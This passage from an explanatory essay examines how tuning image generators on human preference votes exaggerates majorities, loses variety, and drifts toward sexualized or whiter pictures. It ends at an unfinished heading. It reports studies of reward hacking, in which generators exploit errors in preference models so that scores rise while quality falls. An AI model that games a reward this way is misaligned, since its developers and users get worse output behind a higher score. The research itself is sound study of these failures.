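This formula contains only the two generators. Developers train *p* to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, as they would train a preference model. In the example with β = 0.1, the formula yields a 60% win rate only if tuning has raised the odds of the glowing style 58-fold. The method therefore exaggerates majorities just as much as tuning with a separate preference model.

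Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The exact probability of a finished picture is hard to compute for these models, so tuning them requires an approximation. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) credits Diffusion-DPO with solving this problem first. As *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it, developers add noise to a picture and measure how much better the tuned generator predicts that noise than the base model does. Training improves the prediction for winning pictures relative to losing ones. The approximation has the same target as the exact method, but it can lead a generator somewhat away from the exact optimum.

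### What the score leaves out

The preference score depends only on the prompt and the picture, so the objective assumes that value lies on one scale for everyone, does not change with time, and does not depend on what else the viewer has seen.

Personal scores relax the assumption that everyone shares one scale. *Towards General Preference Alignment* drops the Bradley–Terry scale and aims for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a generator that no rival would beat in more than half of the votes. Such a generator can exist even when majorities prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A. But its developers would still judge it by votes, and the other two assumptions would remain.

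The assumption about time matters more as β gets smaller and tuning gets stronger. Suppose support for the glowing style falls from 60% to 40% after people live with pictures in both styles for a month. With β = 1, tuning on the early votes gives the glowing style 60% of the output, while tuning on the later judgments would give it 40%. With β = 0.1, the two figures are 98% and 2%.

The objective also scores each picture separately, so a thousand near-copies of one good picture have the same average as a thousand different pictures with the same score. Only the penalty preserves variety, and at most as much as the base model had.

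### Predicted scores that outrun quality

The calculations so far assume that the preference model predicts the votes correctly, but its errors enter the same formula. If the model overrates a style by 0.41, tuning favours that style as strongly as if it had won 60% of votes between otherwise equal images.

Tuning also selects for such errors. Suppose that real differences and prediction errors are independent, normally distributed, and contribute equally to the variation in scores. A picture that scores two points above the mean will then be, on average, only one point better than the mean. Actual quality still rises with the predicted score, but half as fast. It can fall if tuning reaches unusual pictures on which the model makes larger errors, or if raising the score worsens something that the model hardly measures.

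*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term "reward hacking" for cases where scores rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. According to *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), a common training step makes this more likely. Preference models such as HPSv2.1 give nearly equal scores to pictures for the same prompt. Many training methods then divide the differences between those scores by their spread, so scores of 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 have the same effect as scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Training therefore amplifies differences that may mean nothing. Ban and colleagues reduce this risk by dividing by the spread of a whole batch of prompts, which gives little weight to a prompt whose pictures all score alike.

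The resulting faults vary. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting after tuning on PickScore or HPS. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator trained for 780 steps on another preference model drifted towards animation and added people the prompt didn't call for. A penalty for drift delayed these faults. Ban and colleagues saw the opposite drift, towards photographs. The difference suggests that the direction of drift depends on the particular preference model, its voters or the base model, since tuning that merely exaggerated a universal human taste would probably push generators in one direction.

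### The Arena experiment in detail

Ban and colleagues give the fullest account of over-optimization in a recent generator. They first tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, using either PickScore or their own Arena preference model. The predicted score kept rising, but picture quality soon levelled off and then fell.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, an AI model, judged that quality at five points during training. Each time, it compared the tuned generator's pictures with the base model's on 1,000 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The version tuned on Arena's preference model won at most 50.7% of the comparisons. The PickScore version won at most 46.1% and was behind the base model from the first check. Both versions got steadily worse at including what the prompt requested, while the Arena version's aesthetic results stayed level with the base model's or above them. Ban and colleagues explain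 that a single score lets a gain in beauty make up for a missing object.

This is good evidence that the pictures followed their prompts less well, but weaker evidence that people would have liked them less. People did not vote on the versions tuned on preference alone, and the AI judge's instructions listed faithfulness to the prompt before general quality. With a second AI judge, GPT-5.4, the Arena version scored 41.7% and the PickScore version 51.7%, which reverses their order. Neither judge's results showed a clear gain from either preference model.

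The researchers then added rubrics, lists of yes-or-no questions that an AI judge answers about each picture. One list checks for the requested content and averages 18 questions per prompt. Another checks for unrequested additions, but applies only to strict prompts, such as one for a pixel-art spaceship with no background. For an open prompt such as "cat in red moccasins", the generator may add unrequested details.

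With both lists in place, the tuned generator did much better, but it still exploited the preference score. Ban and colleagues examined 205 of its failures and found that it repeatedly added garbled text nobody had requested and made photographic pictures when the prompt specified another style. Given a prompt for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept to that style, while the tuned version drifted towards realism.

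To stop this, the researchers added vetoes. A picture loses any credit from the preference score if a detector finds garbled text, or if the prompt forbids photorealism and the detector finds more of it than in the base model's output. Passing earns nothing extra, so the generator cannot gain by optimizing for the detector. When the researchers tried a bonus for passing instead, the tuned generator's win rate, as judged by Gemini, was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% with vetoes. Finally, they averaged the weights of the best versions with and without vetoes.

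| What training on FLUX.2-dev rewarded | Win rate against the base model, Gemini | The same, GPT-5.4 | Arena score from human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | – | 1,133 |
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% | Not tested |
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% | Not tested |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | Not tested |
| The same, with a check for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% | 1,190 |
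| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 57.2% | 1,202 |

The last column matters most because it comes from blind votes by people. The margins of error are 13 or 14 points, so chance can't easily explain the final gain of 69 points, but it could explain the 12-point difference between the two tuned versions. Ban and colleagues ran each recipe only once. Their gain on a second generator, Ideogram-4, was smaller, at 20 points.

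Tuning can therefore make a generator produce pictures that people prefer at first sight. *Z-Reward* (2026) also found, in a smaller blind test, that people preferred the tuned generator's pictures. The table suggests that the votes contributed to the gain on Arena, since rewarding requested content alone made the generator much worse than its base model. It also suggests that votes alone were not enough. The vetoes cover only the two faults that the researchers had noticed.

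### Sexualized and whiter pictures

People may not want some of the changes that raise a preference score. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested this without tuning any generator. They took three generators that turn random noise into a picture in a single step, and adjusted the starting noise up to 100 times to raise the picture's score. This method shows which changes a preference model rewards, but a generator tuned on the same score might change less, or in other ways, because training has to find changes that work across many prompts.

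One set of prompts described people in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A separate AI model classified the resulting pictures as neutral or as sexual to some degree. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of sexual pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In some cases, the same prompt produced a clothed person before optimization and an undressed or sexually posed one afterward.

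For other prompts, which named an occupation but not race or gender, the researchers first searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor". They then raised the picture's preference score and classified the person again by comparing the picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

| Score that the researchers raised | Pictures of non-White people that became pictures of White people |
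|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Pictures of White people overwhelmingly continued to show White people. Gender also shifted, and with ImageReward more than 39% of the pictures of women became pictures of men.

The generators make mostly White doctors by default, so almost any change to a carefully chosen starting point could have produced some of this drift. Abdel Magid and colleagues partly address this by showing that the direction of the score matters. When they lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White people were more likely to stay non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more people of other races became Black.

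Preference models also gave different scores to pictures that differed mainly in the person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even when the prompt used an unflattering word such as "dishonest". With occupation prompts, the preference models tended to score men higher in jobs that mostly men do and women higher in jobs that mostly women do. Differences in picture quality probably don't explain these patterns, although the matched pictures also differed in small details like earrings.

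The votes may not be the only cause. CLIP was not trained on votes, yet optimizing for it also turned more than a third of non-White people White. HPS is CLIP with further training on human rankings, and its much higher figure suggests that this training strengthened the tendency. That could reflect the annotators' taste or the pictures they chose from. If the White people in those pictures came from better generators, a preference model could learn to reward whiteness even if no annotator cared about it.

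### Wrong about the votes, or right about misleading votes

A preference model can mispredict votes, and votes can mispredict lasting value. The two failures need different tests and different remedies.

Developers can detect mispredicted votes by asking people to choose between new pictures from the tuned generator and the base model. If the predicted score has risen but the tuned generator does not win more votes, the preference model has mispredicted them. Checking with another preference model is less reliable. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on one score tends to improve other scores with similar biases and to worsen those that measure something else. Two preference models that miss the same flaw can therefore both give a worse picture a higher score.

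More votes also help with this failure. Ban and colleagues repeated their tuning with preference models trained on different numbers of votes. With Gemini as the judge, the tuned generator beat the base model 53.7% of the time with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set of more than 5 million. A stronger penalty and vetoes help too, because they keep the generator away from pictures that the preference model is likely to score wrongly.

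None of this helps if the votes themselves are misleading. The predicted score rises and people vote for the new pictures, so the failure appears only when the same people judge the pictures again later or study them more closely.

In research on text, for example, Zhang, Yu and colleagues report in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that annotators systematically prefer familiar, conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that this preference remains among equally correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a perfect preference model and training method would pass the bias on.

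If votes on pictures have a similar bias, as fluency theory would predict, tuning could magnify it until it is plain in the generator's output, even if it is hardly visible in any one set of votes. For example, a base model might draw a typical castle 60% of the time and an unusual ruin 40% of the time, with the two equally good. If ease of recognition gives the castle just 51% of the votes, tuning with β = 0.1 raises its share of the output to 69%. With β = 0.01, its share would be almost 99%.

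The 69-point gain on Arena shows only that the preference model and its added checks predicted votes well enough for the tuned pictures to win new ones. People cast those votes while comparing two pictures on a screen, so the gain does not measure how long the tuned pictures keep their appeal.

Either failure could explain the changes that Abdel Magid and colleagues found, because nobody asked voters to compare the original pictures with the optimized ones. If voters rejected the sexualized versions, PickScore would be mispredicting the votes, and better data could correct it. If voters preferred the sexualized versions, which is possible given that attractive faces win votes, PickScore's predictions would be correct, and developers would have to decide whether they wanted to maximize votes.

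A developer with a more accurate preference model has less reason to worry about its errors and can choose a smaller β. The generator then follows the votes more closely, so any part of them that reflects a passing reaction also has more influence on its images.

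## Why winning pictures can make a worse collection

A voter compares two pictures, but tuning on the votes changes everything a generator makes. A person could prefer the more vivid picture in every pair without wanting every picture in their books, adverts and news feeds to be vivid. To choose between two ways of tuning a generator, people would have to compare the whole output of both, which they don't do in a pairwise vote. This objection holds even if every voter judges each pair correctly and the preference model predicts every vote.

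### A vivid style and a quieter one

As an invented example, suppose a person's liking for pictures in a vivid style starts at 7 for the first picture and drops by 0.5 with each one after it, while their liking for pictures in a quieter style starts at 6 and drops by 0.1 each time.

| Picture seen | Liking, vivid style | Liking, quieter style |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 6.5 | 5.9 |
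| Third | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Fourth | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Tenth | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Total over ten | 47.5 | 55.5 |

The vivid style scores higher on the first picture but lower from the fourth picture on. The two styles' totals are equal after six pictures, at 34.5 each, and after ten the quieter style is well ahead. Voters who are new to both styles would still choose the vivid picture every time.

A generator that made only quiet pictures would not be ideal either. If tiring of one style doesn't affect how much a viewer likes the other, the best set of ten has four vivid pictures and six quiet ones, with a total of 59.5.

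Votes could correct the problem if the voters had already tired of vivid pictures. On these numbers, someone who had seen three vivid pictures and no quiet ones would rate the next vivid one 5.5 and a quiet one 6, and would vote for the quiet one. Recent votes from heavy users may therefore reflect some of this fatigue. The Pick-a-Pic votes from 2023, which developers still use, probably reflect much less of it, because generated pictures were newer to people then.

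Sameness can also make a collection worse even if nobody tires of it. Suppose 60 of 100 clients want a glowing poster and 40 want a muted one. A glowing draft would win 60% of the votes against a muted one. But if a designer asks a generator for four drafts, four glowing ones would suit only 60 of the clients, while a set that includes both styles would suit all 100.

### Tiring of a style

Most satiation experiments repeat the same picture, song or food, so they provide little evidence about ten different pictures in one style. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) reviews research on how enjoyment falls and attributes the decline to repeated exposure to a stimulus. The worked example holds only if tiring of one picture also reduces liking for others that resemble it.

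According to *When Promoting Similarity Slows Satiation* (2018), the prevailing view is that people tire faster when the things they experience are more similar. Research on food gives this view some support. In two studies reported in *Satiation from Sensory Simulation* (2014), people who repeatedly rated or chose among pictures of similar foods then enjoyed foods with the same taste less, as if they had been eating the pictured foods. The researchers attribute this to the tastes people imagined while looking, so it is not evidence that they tired of how the pictures looked.

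In the closest result for art, Belke and colleagues found that people liked a fluent portrait less after evaluating a similar one by the same artist. The effect is unexplained, but one possible reason is that people tire of a style.

Familiarity with a look can also make people like it more. *Taste in Art* reports that people gave higher ratings to Abstract Expressionist works after a lecture on histology, the study of stained tissue under a microscope. The tissue images were colourful and organic, like the art, and the researchers suggest that familiarity made people more receptive to such patterns. Liking for a style may therefore rise and then fall with familiarity, as it does for a single picture, but nobody has located the peak.

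How quickly people tire of things also depends on how they group them. Redden (2008), in *Reducing Satiation*, found that people's enjoyment of jelly beans declined more slowly when they thought of each one as cherry or orange than when they thought of them all as jelly beans. By analogy, someone who thinks of three pictures as a castle, a portrait and a cat may tire of them more slowly than someone who thinks of them as three more AI pictures. But putting everything in one category doesn't always speed up satiation. In five studies of music, art and food, *When Promoting Similarity Slows Satiation* found that looking for similarities could slow it, because people who thought of their experiences as one category became more aware of the variety within it.

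How much people value variety may depend on how quickly they see one picture after another. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports three experiments in which people preferred a varied series to repetitions of a single item they liked better when the items followed one another without a break. When the items came more slowly, people preferred the repetitions. They also underestimated how much the pace would matter. If this applies to pictures, sameness should do more harm in a social media feed than in posters that someone changes once a year.

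In a stream of uniformly striking pictures, each one may also make the next look more ordinary, even to viewers who aren't bored. *Beauty in abstract paintings* reports that images look less beautiful after very beautiful ones.

None of these experiments showed people many different generated pictures in one style over several weeks. It is reasonable to infer from related findings that people would tire of such a style, but how much and how quickly is unknown.

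### Variety before and after tuning

There is much more direct evidence that tuning reduces variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on either PickScore or HPSv2 and compared the tuned models' pictures with those of the base models. One of their measures, the Vendi score, is roughly the number of clearly different pictures in a sample.

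| Base model and score used for tuning | Vendi score before tuning | After tuning | After tuning with a penalty for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 79.0 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 72.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |

Tuning roughly halved the variety in all four cases, and the penalty for drifting from the base model restored little of what was lost. In theory, a strong enough penalty would preserve more, but in practice training applies it only to pictures the generator still makes. Once a generator has stopped making muted country roads, training no longer includes any, so it provides no signal to bring them back.

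*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness of the penalty. A diffusion generator settles the broad composition of a picture early, while the picture is still mostly noise. In the paper's measurements, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in variety. But the usual formula divides the drift at each step by the amount of noise, so the penalty is weakest in the early steps, when variety most depends on it. The paper's method applies a stronger constraint to the early steps and none to the later ones.

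They also added a reward that depends on the whole set of pictures. During training, a program sorts the *N* pictures for a prompt into groups that look alike, and each picture in a group of size *n* earns a bonus of

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{n}}$$

If 15 of 16 pictures show an elephant from the front and one shows it from the side, the side view gets a bonus of 4 and each of the others gets about 1.03. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and PickScore, the two changes raised a measure of visual variety by 19% over ordinary tuning, without lowering the preference score. The comparison doesn't include the untuned generator, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety remained.

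A generator that makes similar pictures by default might still produce varied ones when asked. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using 3,200 prompts that explicitly called for different faces, styles, layouts, or kinds of light and tone. They tuned the generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with four methods. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column measures whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions.

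| Tuning method | HPSv2.1 score | Range of styles | Range of layouts | Correct objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.623 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.636 |

The two methods that raised the preference score most also narrowed the range of styles, in one case by three quarters. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. SRPO widened the range of styles, but its preference score ended below that of the untuned generator.

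Chen and colleagues' method did show this. They noticed that HPSv2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, and that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers a glossy picture's score. Their method learns a numerical correction with a similar effect and applies it whenever the preference model scores a picture. Its success suggests that much of the lost variety came from a particular bias in the preference model and was not an unavoidable result of higher scores. However, Chen and colleagues tested their own method, and the base generator may already have had some preference tuning.

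Some loss of variety can be an improvement. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) warns that Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets a high variety score largely because it follows prompts inconsistently. If the prompt asks for a cat and one picture shows a dog, the set is more varied but no better. Part of the drop in variety for Stable Diffusion 1.5 could therefore come from fewer errors. This explanation does not fit the FLUX results, because the two versions with the narrowest range also got more objects wrong.

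People have also judged variety directly. In *ImageReFL* (2025), 20 people cast 4,800 votes comparing pictures from ordinary tuning on a preference score with pictures from a hybrid method that leaves the early steps to the base model. They judged the hybrid's pictures more varied and closer to the prompt in every test, and higher in quality in all but one.

### Why casual users miss the loss

Gwern argues in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the loss of variety persists because tuning makes the default pictures look better, while the loss is visible only across a large body of output. Someone trying a generator for the first time sees the improvement and has no reason to suspect the loss.

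In the last section's example, tuning raised the share of glowing country roads from 50% to 98%. A user who sees one glowing road can infer almost nothing about which version made it. Seeing five in a row would allow a much better guess, since the tuned version would produce them 90% of the time and the base model only 3% of the time. But few people request the same scene five times. On Arena, a voter sees one picture from each of two generators, so no single vote can penalize a generator for repetition.

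### Requests for ugly and unhappy pictures

A narrow default matters less if users can get something else by asking. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested requests that run against common taste. They had an AI model add requests for features people usually dislike, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or smudged objects, to 300 ordinary captions. Artists use such effects deliberately, for example for satire or to express fear.

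Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the altered prompt. An AI judge, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, then decided which picture fitted the altered prompt better. The test is easy to pass, because the second picture only has to be slightly closer to what the altered prompt requested. DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, failed about 64% of the time.

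Only some generators failed this way. DanceFlux and Playground, a version of Stable Diffusion XL tuned for beauty, succeeded significantly less often than their base models. The difference was not significant for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore (p = 0.57), although its pictures for the altered prompts still looked more conventionally attractive than the base model's. Google's Nano Banana followed the altered prompts well, so a generator that makes polished pictures by default can still make ugly ones when asked.

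To test unhappy faces, Guo and colleagues wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted one of four emotions into each. They used BLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to score how clearly each face showed the requested emotion.

| Generator | Happy | Angry | Fearful | Sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Flux Krea | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
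| Nano Banana | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

DanceFlux became better at happy faces and much worse at other expressions, often producing a neutral or cheerful face instead. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own team's taste, did not lose negative emotions this way. But it also started from an earlier, less processed version of Flux, so tuning to one team's taste may not be the reason.

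The preference models help explain these failures. When Guo and colleagues gave them an altered prompt and both pictures, HPSv3 gave a higher score to the picture that better fit the prompt only 38% of the time. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1 and 85% for PickScore, compared with 91% for CLIP, the model both started from. HPSv2.1 may do worse than PickScore because HPD v2's instructions put picture quality ahead of fit to the prompt.

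Existing art also scored low. Guo and colleagues ran HPSv3 on about 10,000 paintings with AI-written captions. The paintings averaged 5.86, below the average for most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while attractive AI pictures typically score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so bad captions probably don't explain the low scores.

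People have admired *The Scream* for more than a century, so it is a better test of lasting value than any generated picture. Its low score shows that HPSv3 is a poor guide to lasting value, at least for this painting. HPSv3 may still predict votes accurately, because nobody asked voters to choose between *The Scream* and a glossy AI picture, and many might have chosen the AI picture. The comparison with generators is also rough, since their scores came from different prompts.

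Guo and colleagues concede that a population has a statistically average or most common taste, and that a generator may reasonably follow it by default. They also accept that the preference models work as their developers intended. They object to letting the average override an explicit request. A defender of tuning can accept that too, since a gloomy picture that nobody requested is different from one that a user described in detail. The two sides still disagree about how narrow the default should be when most users never think to ask for anything else.

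### Sameness without preference tuning

Generators can converge on stock scenes even when nobody is training them. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. LLaVA described each picture in at most 50 words, the generator made a new picture from the description, and the cycle repeated 100 times. They ran 700 of these loops, using 100 varied prompts and seven levels of randomness in the descriptions.

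One loop began with a prime minister studying documents during a fragile peace deal, passed through people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the final scenes from all the loops into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The number depends on the sorting method, which found between 14 and 20 groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately.

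No preference tuning took place during the loops, so repeated votes cannot have caused the drift. Elgammal (2026) points out in *‘Visual elevator music’* that people also lose details when they describe a picture or draw one from a description. A lighthouse remains through many rounds because it is easy to name and draw, unlike a fragile peace deal. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may have added to the drift.

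Hintze and colleagues repeated the test with four generators and four describing models. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, and the choice of generator for only 0.2%. This suggests that the captions mattered more than the generators, although it measures how fast the text changed, not how similar the final pictures were. The models could also have brought biases from earlier training into the loops, so the study shows that pictures can become more alike without further tuning, but not that tuning is harmless.

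Training data and other design changes may also contribute. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make pictures for training object-recognition programs. Programs trained on the newer generators' pictures did worse on real photographs. They attribute this partly to a narrow, attractive range of pictures and partly to unnatural texture and fine detail. More detailed prompts improved the results. But the generators differ in size, data and training methods, so the trend does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

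*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the sameness of language models' output to their base models. It also describes how models trained on other models' output can inherit and amplify a lack of variety. The same could happen to image generators trained on generated pictures.

These other causes make it hard to explain sameness in a finished product. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 made three pictures for "marriage" and three for "freedom". Rings and hearts recurred in the first set, and open arms or released birds in the second, while other generators produced different images for the same words. Preference tuning could have caused the repetition, but so could captions that usually pair marriage with rings. To separate these causes, someone would have to give GPT-Image-2 and its base model the same prompts, as Liu, Li and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion.

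## Ways to ask raters about lasting value

Developers can't learn from a pairwise vote whether people will keep liking a picture, or how it fits among a hundred others from the same generator. New instructions, rubrics and personal scores can make votes a better record of what people like at first sight, but people still judge within seconds. To measure lasting value, developers would have to ask raters later or after more thought, or show them something other than a pair.

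### Judging the same thing many times

The most developed procedure comes from research on car design. Carbon and Leder designed it to simulate how people get to know a product in everyday life (*The Repeated Evaluation Technique (RET)*, 2005). Participants rate how attractive each design is, then judge all the designs on many other qualities, and finally rate their attractiveness again. In the original study, attractiveness ratings rose only for innovative car designs, though less innovative ones had started out relatively attractive.

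Gerger, Leder and colleagues (2011), in *When the Others Matter*, repeated the test with 27 students and 18 pictures of car interiors. Between the two rounds, the students rated every interior on 25 scales, such as "elegant", "tacky" and "easily operated". In a second experiment, 54 other students each saw either only innovative interiors or only conventional ones. The table gives average attractiveness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

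| Interiors that each student saw | Conventional, before and after | Innovative, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 3.35 → 3.32 | 2.90 → 3.75 |
| One kind only | 2.96 → 3.60 | 3.26 → 3.77 |

In the first row, raters would probably have voted for the conventional interiors before the exercise and for the innovative ones after it. Quick votes would miss this kind of reversal. Repetition alone probably didn't cause it, since merely looking at challenging portraits did not have this effect in Belke and colleagues' experiments.

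In the second row, where students saw only one kind of interior, both kinds gained by similar amounts. Students who saw only innovative interiors rated them barely more innovative (3.58) than the other group rated the conventional ones (3.41). Innovativeness therefore seems hard to judge without a comparison, like the number of KY programs a candidate had written. An unusual generated picture might likewise gain more when raters see it among glossy pictures than among other unusual ones, so the technique does not measure a fixed amount of lasting appeal.

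Münder, Vitale and Carbon (2025), in *Back to the future*, tried the technique on ten artificial sounds for accelerating electric cars. In a session of about an hour, 83 participants (46 BMW employees and 37 students) rated how much they liked each sound and how innovative it was. They then rated how powerful, sustainable, emotional and pleasant each sound was, and repeated the first two ratings. On a 7-point scale, liking rose by 0.23 points on average and perceived innovativeness fell by 0.21. Both changes were statistically significant. Liking did not rise significantly more for innovative sounds, contrary to what Münder and colleagues had expected.

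They nevertheless conclude that people reject novel sounds at first and come to appreciate them. Their first round contradicts this, because the sounds that seemed more innovative were already better liked (a correlation of 0.64 across the ten sounds). Vitale, who composed the sounds, works for BMW. The study's four extra scales may also have been too few to produce the original effect. *Predicting Preferences for Innovative Design* (Carbon, 2015) describes the technique as using about 10 to 25 scales.

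Carbon says the technique brings people's judgments close to those they would reach after weeks or months of use, but the article gives no data comparing the two. It reports that people with rigid attitudes still preferred the less innovative product after the exercise, so more thought doesn't move everyone in the same direction.

The procedure is also slow. Gerger and colleagues' students gave 29 ratings for each interior. Münder's participants spent an hour on ten sounds. In that time, someone voting at the pace of Papadopoulos and colleagues' participants could judge about 330 pairs of pictures. Developers could hardly collect millions of judgments this way, but they could use the procedure on a few hundred pictures to check whether a preference model undervalues unusual ones.

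### Asking again after weeks

Developers can wait until raters have become familiar with an image before asking for a rating, instead of simulating that familiarity. In the poster experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the difference in satisfaction appeared only in the telephone calls weeks later, so an immediate rating would have missed it.

Waiting a month need not delay tuning much, since the Arena votes that Ban and colleagues used took more than a year to accumulate. A bigger problem is that people normally keep the picture they chose and never see the other one again. They may also like a picture more because it is theirs, or leave it on their phone out of inertia. To compare winning and losing pictures, a researcher would have to assign some people the picture that lost.

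Developers would not need a delayed answer for every vote. They could follow up a random sample and train a second model to predict how much a picture's score changes. If *s*(*x*) is the score from first votes and *c*(*x*) the predicted change, the generator would be tuned on

$$s_{\text{later}}(x)=s(x)+c(x)$$

Suppose that glowing country roads win 60% of first votes against muted ones but only 52% after a month. The gap between their scores falls from 0.41 to 0.08, so *c* is 0.33 lower for the glowing style than for the muted one. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, ideal tuning on the corrected scores would make 69% of the output glowing instead of 98%. But the second model would make errors too, and tuning could exploit them.

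Liang, Hu and colleagues tried a related idea with language models in *RLHS* (2025). They trained models that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Evaluators gave feedback on the advice only after seeing a simulation of its consequences. The resulting models served users better than models trained on immediate feedback. Neither this work nor *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, whose raters repeated some comparisons after three days, concerned pictures. Simulation would also be harder for pictures, because the main consequence of choosing one is how the viewer later feels about it, which nobody can show them in advance.

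Long-term evidence would also provide a check that current methods lack. In *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, a review of research on tuning image generators to people's wishes, Yan and Cheng (2026) warn that researchers often evaluate the results with automatic scores that may share the assumptions of the scores used in tuning. They list longitudinal studies, which follow people over time, as one evaluation method. But the main human evidence for Ban and colleagues' tuned generator, for example, is immediate votes.

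### One picture at a time

Rating pictures one at a time is the simplest way to match how people usually see them. It also lets raters say that a picture is bad, which a relative score cannot show.

Showing pictures one at a time does not fully remove comparison. In a study by Gerger and colleagues, students rated interiors one at a time, yet their ratings depended on the other interiors in the set. In a strict test, each person sees only one of the pictures being compared, which requires more people.

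How many more raters single ratings require depends on how much of the difference people notice without a comparison. Suppose that liking follows a bell curve and that picture A would win 60% of votes against picture B. For an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 194 votes. With single ratings, the same test takes about 122 people per picture, or 244 in all, if A's lead is just as large when people see the pictures alone. If the lead is half as large, the test takes about 490 people per picture.

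A researcher who collects too few ratings and finds no difference could therefore conclude that a small but real preference was only an effect of seeing the images side by side. This could have happened with the repainted portraits discussed earlier, where forced choices detected differences that ratings missed. Single ratings are also still first impressions unless the researcher delays them.

### Judging whole sets

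To measure how much sameness makes a set of pictures less appealing, researchers could ask raters to compare ten pictures from one generator with ten from another and choose the set they would rather have. The Bradley–Terry formula works unchanged when the items compared are sets. Ban and colleagues' training already made 24 pictures for each prompt, so scoring them as a group would require no extra pictures.

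The difficulty is working out which pictures deserve the credit. If a model learns to predict *V*(*S*), the value that people place on a set *S*, training could reward each picture *x* by how much the set would lose without it:

$$V(S)-V(S\setminus\{x\})$$

Suppose a set contains nine pictures in the vivid style from the earlier example and one in the quieter style. Removing the quiet picture lowers liking by 6 points, while removing a vivid one lowers it by only 3. The quiet picture therefore gets twice the reward, even though raters would pick a vivid picture over it at first sight.

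Developers already use automatic versions of this idea. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes how the image-generation company Krea trained a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones. Because rewarding picture quality can lead such a model to settle on one safe style, Lee and colleagues added a reward for visual differences between pictures in the same group. When they gradually reduced this reward, variety quickly collapsed, so they kept it throughout training.

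Such a reward treats difference as good in itself, so it could favour nine poor pictures that happen to differ. Human judgments of sets would avoid that but would have their own bias. Repetition is obvious when ten pictures are shown in a grid, but someone who sees them months apart may hardly notice it. The value of variety seems to depend on pace, as in the experiments by Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, so raters should see the pictures at roughly the pace at which people will encounter them, although this makes set judgments slow again.

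### Tuning to a chosen taste

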